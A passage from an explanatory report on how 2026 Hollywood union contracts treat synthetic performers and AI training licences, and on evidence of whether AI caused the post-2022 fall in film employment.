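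The producer has two ways to avoid the rule. One is to base the clerk on a real actor, which makes her a digital replica. The producer then needs the actor's consent and must pay at least the daily minimum for the use of an independent replica. The same applies if the clerk has one actor's recognisable eyes because the producer typed that actor's name into the prompt. The other way is to hire a human for the voice alone. The clerk then falls outside the definition of a synthetic performer, even if software generates her face and every movement. The producer would pay the voice actor for perhaps one day in a recording booth instead of ten on set. This looks like the most serious weakness in the definition, since a voice costs little and a good one would improve the result anyway.

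The contract would probably not apply to a foreign production such as Lionsgate Play's *Eklavya*, which has a synthetic lead, unless the Indian producers had signed it.

### Licensing a library

Suppose Universal lets Google train its public video model on Universal's films for $300 million. Universal has to notify the three unions in writing, and they could challenge a failure to do so as a breach of contract. Each union can request a meeting, under a confidentiality agreement that may prevent it from telling its members the price. The unions can ask for a share of the $300 million, but Universal can refuse. Their contracts give them no veto, although individual actors may have separate rights under state likeness laws.

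The right to notice still has some value, because unions that know what licences sell for can make a much better case for a share of the revenue in the next negotiations, and the AMPTP could no longer call that revenue hypothetical.

| Case | Who must get notice | Who must consent | Who gets paid | What the union can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd copied from real extras | The extras | Each extra | The extras, for their work and usually for reuse | Enforce consent and the minimum number of humans |
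| Crowd of invented people | SAG-AFTRA, if they count as synthetic performers | Nobody | Nobody automatically, beyond the required humans | Bargain, then seek damages |
| Invented supporting character | SAG-AFTRA | Nobody | Nobody automatically | Bargain, then seek damages |
| Library licensed to train a public model | WGA, SAG-AFTRA and DGA | None of the unions or their members | The studio | Ask for a meeting and a share |

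In the first three cases, the studio also has to consult the director.

Hardly any of the AI deals film companies have made so far would trigger the duty to notify. The custom models that Runway and Adobe agreed to train for studios are not for public use, Netflix owns InterPositive, and Disney's agreement with OpenAI barred training. The duty seems to apply only to the kind of licence Google has been seeking, which no major studio has announced.

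They also depend on developers paying for films, so the unions have a strong interest in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. On 29 October the three unions joined others in a brief supporting the newspaper, the WGA reported.

### No strike before 2030

SAG-AFTRA members approved their contract with 91.4 percent of the vote on a turnout of 19.3 percent, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. About 18 percent of eligible members therefore voted for it and fewer than 2 percent against. The result shows that opponents were few or poorly organised, but because four-fifths of eligible members did not vote, it is a weak endorsement by the membership as a whole.

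RedShark News (2026) reported that critics inside the union consider "significant additional value" too vague and expect studios to test its limits. They also object to the contract's length. Hollywood contracts usually last three years, but this one lasts four, and the union has given up the chance to strike over synthetic performers until 2030. In July 2022, four years before the contract took effect, no company was selling a text-to-video generator to film-makers. Another four years could easily produce uses of AI that the negotiators did not anticipate.

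Crabtree-Ireland replied that the deal would "ensure synthetics remain the exception in our industry instead of the rule". The union expects the test and the threat of arbitration to limit synthetics to a few unusual cases. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process lets both sides discuss real projects as the technology changes and make the rules more concrete in the next contract.

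The complaint about vagueness is the weaker of the two. A precise definition written in 2026 would probably have been out of date by 2028, and studio lawyers would have looked for gaps in it. Vague wording also worries studios, because they cannot know what an arbitrator will decide. But the critics are right that the union is taking a considerable risk by giving up strikes for so long. If an arbitrator ruled in 2027 that saving money counts as significant value, SAG-AFTRA would be bound by that ruling until the contract ends in June 2030, and its members could not strike to change it.

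The studios wanted four-year contracts, and in return for the extra year they offered the union more generous terms than usual, including record payments into health plans, according to TheWrap. For a working actor, health insurance this year may matter more than the risk of losing a part to a synthetic performer in 2029.

The writers' contract expires two months before the actors', so the two unions could again strike together in the summer of 2030. Contracts for crews and animation workers end in July 2027, so they are the next Hollywood workers who can bargain over AI with the threat of a strike.

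## What is known about the effect on jobs

When the unions bargained in 2026, their members were already short of work. American film and television production employed almost a third fewer people in 2025 than in 2022, and Los Angeles lost jobs at about the same rate. Most of the decline came before studios were using AI footage in finished films, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Some people have probably lost work to AI, especially since 2025, but nobody has a reliable count.

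### Employment since 2022

Payroll jobs in film and video production fell 36 percent from a peak of 289,100 in October 2022 to a preliminary 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). Producers employed about 244,000 people in 2019, so about 45,000 of the 104,000 lost jobs had existed only during the boom that followed the pandemic.

The latest national figures cover a wider group that includes cinemas and recording studios. The group employed 328,400 people in October 2026, down slightly from 330,400 in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. Its unemployment rate rose from 10.7 percent in September to 19.3 percent in October. However, that rise may be due to chance, because payrolls grew that month and the unemployment rate comes from a household survey that reaches few film workers.

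In Los Angeles County, film and sound recording jobs fell from 149,900 in 2022 to 101,100 in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*. The California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026) shows 97,400 jobs in April 2026, 2.2 percent fewer than a year earlier.

FilmLA, the non-profit organisation that coordinates filming permits, publishes a count of shoot days, or days on which a crew films on location. Los Angeles had 36,792 shoot days in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2026) and 19,694 in 2025 (FilmLA, *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*). The decline has continued in 2026, although FilmLA titled its first-quarter report *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026). The third quarter had 4,171 shoot days, 4.8 percent fewer than a year before (MyNewsLA,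 *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%*, 2026).

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production jobs (yearly average) | 280,000 | 217,000 | 193,000 | 185,200 (February 2026) |
| Los Angeles County film and sound jobs (yearly average) | 149,900 | 109,600 | 101,100 | 97,400 (April 2026) |
| Los Angeles shoot days | 36,792 | 23,480 | 19,694 | 14,003 (January to September 2026) |

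All three measures have gaps. The payroll counts leave out self-employed workers, who are numerous in film. FilmLA's count leaves out filming on studio stages, so it misses productions like *Moses*, which Jon Erwin shot indoors. If a director replaces a real desert with a generated one, the count of shoot days falls even if the same people work on the film. Hours worked behind the camera may be a better guide. The Wall Street Journal found that they had fallen 36 percent since 2022, according to The Washington Times.

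### Fewer series, cheaper places, strikes and mergers

Streaming companies caused much of the boom and much of the collapse. They made 260 series in the United States in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles County study described in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). The companies raced to attract subscribers, whose payments did not cover the cost of the programmes, and then cut their budgets. Production had already lost 37,000 jobs by April 2023, when AI video was still limited to short, wobbly clips and the writers' strike was a month away.

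The strikes cut employment to 204,100 in October 2023. It recovered to 232,800 by the following February, then fell again as studios ordered less. By December 2024, the industry had lost 85 percent of the jobs it would lose by February 2026. Netflix did not announce its first AI-generated final footage in a full-scale series or film until July 2025. The losses in Los Angeles also came early, with about 40,000 of the 49,000 jobs lost between 2022 and 2025 disappearing in the first year.

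Production has also left California for places with lower costs or larger tax breaks. Between 2019 and 2025, the county's share of American streaming series fell from 34.6 to 23.6 percent. Its production of cinema films fell 52 percent, and according to the county study, more than three-quarters of the decline was due to lost market share. The response to California's expanded tax credit supports this explanation. Film and television projects with the credit accounted for 505 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier, and the CBS drama *Tracker* moved to Los Angeles from British Columbia.

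National employment in the industry fell 31 percent between 2022 and 2025, almost as much as in Los Angeles, so the work cannot only have moved from Los Angeles to other states. Some of it went abroad and some disappeared. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) describes an international fall in production spending, and Luminate (2026), an entertainment data company, found that many other production centres were also struggling.

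Mergers will probably eliminate more jobs. Hall cites an estimate that Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery put about 6,000 jobs at risk worldwide, 2,495 of them in Greater Los Angeles. Most are in areas such as corporate management, technology and property, so few film crews are directly affected. Crews would suffer more if the merged company ordered fewer films.

### Why AI's share is hard to isolate

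OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one month after film employment peaked. Any comparison of the years before and after its release therefore also compares the streaming boom with its aftermath.

Productivity figures can mislead about the effect of AI for a similar reason. Output per hour in film and sound recording rose 21 percent in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. During the strikes that year, studios went on selling films they had already made while many of the people who made them were not working. In 2024 the increase was 6.7 percent.

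AI might already be replacing film crews in advertising, because a company can now generate a convincing 30-second commercial without a shoot. Location filming for commercials in Los Angeles fell 15.9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while location filming for television fell 2.8 percent. However, commercials do not qualify for California's tax credit, which brought in many television productions that quarter, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference is due to AI.

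Some losses would not appear in American statistics. Studios send much of their rotoscoping abroad, so workers in countries such as India may be the first to lose that work. When a production doesn't hire an assistant in the first place, no layoff is recorded. Some workers also hide their use of AI; one video editor told researchers, "I could be seen as expendable."

### Two attempts to measure it

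Patrick Adler and Taner Osman interviewed more than 20 people, including that editor, for *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study for Otis College, a Los Angeles art school. They also analysed job records from across California's creative industries, which had lost about 114,000 jobs since late 2022. Film, television and sound had lost 29.6 percent of their jobs. They conclude that AI was not responsible for these losses.

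Adler and Osman reasoned that if AI were destroying jobs, the occupations whose tasks it can do most easily should shrink fastest. They ranked occupations using three existing indexes of exposure to AI. Employment in the most exposed quarter had grown faster than in the rest of the economy. Writers and artists had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, who seem less exposed, had lost them.

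They then attributed about half of the 114,000 lost jobs to national trends in these industries and about half to conditions specific to California. If firms in expensive California had turned to AI faster than firms elsewhere, the state should have done worst in the industries most exposed to AI, but it did not.

These tests are useful, but they are weaker evidence about film than the conclusion suggests. An exposure index measures whether software can do a worker's tasks. A set carpenter has low exposure because software cannot saw timber, but a studio that generates a palace with AI does not need the carpenter. Actors could lose work to generated crowds in the same way. The second test would also miss any AI effect that was equally strong across the country, because it would treat that effect as an industry trend. The creative industries in the study include fashion and software, so growth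 in one field can hide losses in another.

The timing of the film losses still supports Adler and Osman's main point. In a companion update, Otis College (2026) wrote more cautiously that AI was "not the main cause", which fits the evidence better. It also reported that the number of creative professionals in California grew 2.1 percent in 2025, while creative industries as a whole lost jobs. The growth figure is partly a forecast based on earlier trends.

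In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis summarizes his study of artists across the United States, which compared occupations before and after late 2022. He used a method called difference in differences. For example, if pay had been rising 3 percent a year for both writers and dancers, and afterwards rose 1 percent for writers and 4 percent for dancers, the method would attribute a loss of 3 percentage points to the writers' greater exposure to AI. This assumes that pay in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is risky in film, where writers and dancers depend on different employers.

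Makridis used payroll data, household surveys and a survey that asked workers directly about AI. He found no sharp fall in earnings. Some estimates showed weaker employment growth in occupations more exposed to AI, but others did not. Hours changed more clearly than pay, possibly because artists were experimenting more and making more versions. He warned that AI could still be displacing workers, because employers can cut hiring before they change pay.

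His study covers artists of every kind over the first few years of generative AI, and its index measures exposure to language models, which write text. It therefore provides little evidence of how a good video generator affects a visual-effects company.

### What became of the 2024 forecast

In January 2024, CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* forecast that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including 118,500 in film, television and animation, or 21.4 percent of the jobs in those industries. The Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association, which were among the groups that commissioned the report, said its findings needed urgent attention, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact* (2024).

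CVL based the forecast on a survey of 300 executives and managers in November and December 2023, combined with estimates of how many tasks in each job AI could affect. Three-quarters of the respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. But only a quarter of their businesses had an AI programme in place, so some respondents must have been counting small experiments or plans.

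A job counted as disrupted in the forecast if AI consolidated, replaced or eliminated a significant number of its tasks (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The 203,800 figure can therefore include jobs that were not lost, though many people read it as a prediction of job losses. A sound editor who kept her job but no longer cleaned up dialogue by hand could be among the 118,500.

Film production payrolls fell 19 percent between December 2023 and February 2026. The similarity to CVL's forecast of 21.4 percent means little, because CVL was forecasting changes to tasks across 555,000 jobs, more than twice as many as the payroll figure covers, and most of the fall had causes other than AI. The county study of November 2026, which CVL worked on, attributes most of the decline in film production to lost market share.

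The executives predicted the technology's progress more accurately than its effect on employment. Forty-four percent expected AI to produce convincing foreign-language dubbing within three years, and 47 percent expected it to make good three-dimensional objects and realistic sound. AI can now do all of this, so the executives were, if anything, too cautious.

### The occupations most exposed

The evidence of change is clearest for visual-effects artists. AI now does much of the rotoscoping, removes wires from stunt shots and enlarges low-resolution pictures. These tasks suit AI because anyone can see whether they have been done correctly. The owner of an effects company told Otis College's researchers that AI also creates new work. One well-known television production had 15 artists fixing AI output, and their wages cancelled out the savings. That work may not last, because the output of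 better models needs less fixing.

An editor gave the most direct account of a lost job, saying that a production no longer had the budget for an assistant editor and had recommended "all these great tools" instead. This is only one case, and budgets were shrinking anyway. By September 2026, post-production workers were so short of work that legislators had sent Governor Gavin Newsom a bill for a new tax credit (Guzman-Lopez, 2026, *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?*). Assistants' jobs also train future editors, so losing them could leave a shortage of experienced people ten years later.

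Storyboard and concept artists compete with software that can draw a scene in seconds. Makridis found that artists use AI mainly for ideas, drafts and other early work, which is the kind of work these two groups sell. A director who once paid for ten sketches of a spaceship may now generate nine and pay an artist for one finished drawing. None of the studies measured such losses. In CVL's survey, only about 15 percent of film and television executives expected AI to displace storyboard artists, half as many as expected it to displace sound editors. That share looks too low now that Lionsgate and A24 are using or building storyboard tools.

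Background actors can lose work whenever a production generates a crowd with AI. Union minimums protect only the first extras hired for a crowd. The hundreds of people that AI added to *Moses* do not all represent lost jobs, because without AI Erwin might have copied his extras with ordinary effects or not made the series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 19,410 actors in film and sound recording in 2025 but does not list extras separately.

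In dubbing, software can translate a line, speak it in a copy of the original actor's voice and move the lips to match. The people who lose work are mostly voice actors in countries such as Germany and Mexico, so American employment figures would not show these losses. American actors' new right to refuse such copies does not guarantee work for these voice actors. Audiences may protect them better, as suggested by Amazon's decision to withdraw its AI dub of *Banana Fish* after viewers complained.

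AI could affect almost all of an animator's work, from backgrounds to the movement between poses. So far there is more evidence of pressure to work faster than of redundancies. A 3D animator told the Otis researchers that AI "sets unrealistic expectations for how fast things can be made". That matches Makridis's finding that hours changed before pay. A studio that expects six weeks' work in four may hire fewer people for its next series, even if it cuts no existing jobs.

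Set builders lose work only indirectly, when a production decides not to build something. Workers on *Moses* still had to stack cardboard columns, but that takes hours rather than weeks. AI artists who design settings have gained work, though there are probably fewer of them than there would be workers in a construction crew. No study has measured how many jobs have been lost and gained, and carpenters are unlikely to get many of the new ones.

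### Whether cheaper production means more production

Supporters of AI often argue that if films cost less, studios will make more of them and employ as many people as before. Woods (2026), a producer, makes a version of this argument in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*. He hopes that lower barriers will bring stories to the screen that nobody could otherwise afford to film.

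If AI removes a share *s* of the labour in a shot, the industry has to produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as many such shots to keep total hours the same. A saving of 20 percent requires 1.25 times the output, 50 percent requires twice the output, and 80 percent requires five times.

AI affects only some of the work on a film, so output would have to rise less to keep total employment steady than if AI affected all of it. If a film takes 100,000 hours of labour, including 10,000 on visual effects, and AI halves the effects work, the film would take 95,000 hours. The industry would then need to make only about 5 percent more films to restore the total hours. But effects artists would still have 47 percent less work than before, while everybody else would have 5 percent more. Total employment could therefore hold up, as optimists expect, even if a particular craft loses much of its work.

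A studio that spends its savings from AI on more footage may still pay less in wages. For example, it might replace a $100,000 shot, nearly all of it wages, with a $50,000 shot that includes $10,000 for software and computing. Its old budget would then buy two shots, but wages would fall from nearly $100,000 to $80,000, and the other $20,000 would go to the AI company.

So far there is little sign of a large increase in output. The number of American streaming series fell 23 percent between 2022 and 2025. In Los Angeles County, studios completed 157 scripted productions in 2024, down from 228 in 2022, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. Nationally, industry output fell 1.4 percent in 2024. These figures mostly come from before AI was common on film sets, so they do not disprove the argument. But production would have to recover these losses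 before it could reach twice its old level.

More recent signs are mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, shoot days in Los Angeles rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier for feature films and more than doubled for television comedies. FilmLA attributed much of the comedy increase to the tax credit. Location filming of online content, including short vertical dramas, rose 16.3 percent. Netflix is spending more on content, but part of the increase covers higher prices, and it makes many of its programmes outside the United States.

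The number of titles may also be a poor guide to employment. Two people made *Dreams of Violets* in two months. At that rate, a hundred films would provide the equivalent of about 33 full-time jobs for a year.

### What Sarandos, Erwin, Damon and the crew unions expect

Ted Sarandos has the most optimistic view of the four, at least in public. In July he said that Netflix was "making higher quality output more quickly and efficiently" than traditional methods allowed, according to The Standard. He expects Netflix to put its savings into more programmes. That is believable for Netflix, which competes for viewers' time and has a growing budget, but less convincing as a forecast for the whole industry. Skydance, for example, has debts to repay and has promised to cut costs.

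Erwin argues that AI enlarges the sets but doesn't change the core of film-making, which he defines as "the relationship between the actor, the director and the camera". That definition leaves out most of the people on a set, such as carpenters and extras, who could lose work without any change to that relationship. His better argument is that cheap methods make new productions possible. *Moses* employed 100 people for a week in Los Angeles, and a conventional biblical epic might well have been filmed in Morocco or not made at all.

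In October, Ben Affleck dismissed predictions that AI will wipe out jobs as propaganda and said that "more people technically are being employed" (Fore, 2026, *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*). If he meant film production, his claim about employment conflicts with the official figures.

AFP may have misread Matt Damon when it cited him as an actor concerned about how many crew members the new methods would need. It quoted a remark he made to *The Telegraph* about *The Odyssey*, which Christopher Nolan filmed on three continents. Damon doubted that people would get "the resources to shoot movies that way for much longer". The News International's *Christopher Nolan disagrees with Matt Damon on Hollywood's future* (2026) quotes more of the remark, and Damon does not mention AI there. He was talking about his last chance to make a film on that scale. Studios could stop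 paying for such films because of weak ticket sales or high interest rates. Nolan, the president of the Directors Guild, disagreed with Damon and said that cinema could still produce epics.

In early December, the Egyptian site فيتو reported Damon's comments on AI at a BAFTA event (*مات ديمون*, 2026). He said that AI might change parts of production but was not a real threat to actors and directors for now, because audiences want to see real people. He thought it could write formulaic scripts but not a work with its author's own vision. This is consistent with his earlier warning, because actors and directors could keep their jobs even if the industry no longer sent hundreds of crew members across three continents.

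The crew unions are more worried, with good reason, since their members do much of the work that AI removes. *The Animation Guild Releases GenAI Study* describes a task force of members who spent a year consulting experts, and reports that AI was members' top priority in the guild's contract negotiations. The guild wants human-made art to survive, and its members' income depends on it. IATSE has accepted AI on film sets and focused on limiting how many workers it displaces.

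Both unions will bargain again in 2027 with many members out of work. In *President Trump says 'Hollywood is dead.'* (Bushman, 2026), Los Angeles film workers describe "a dying industry" and a future that is "incredibly uncertain". A shortage of work gives members a stronger reason to demand limits on AI but also makes a long strike harder to afford.
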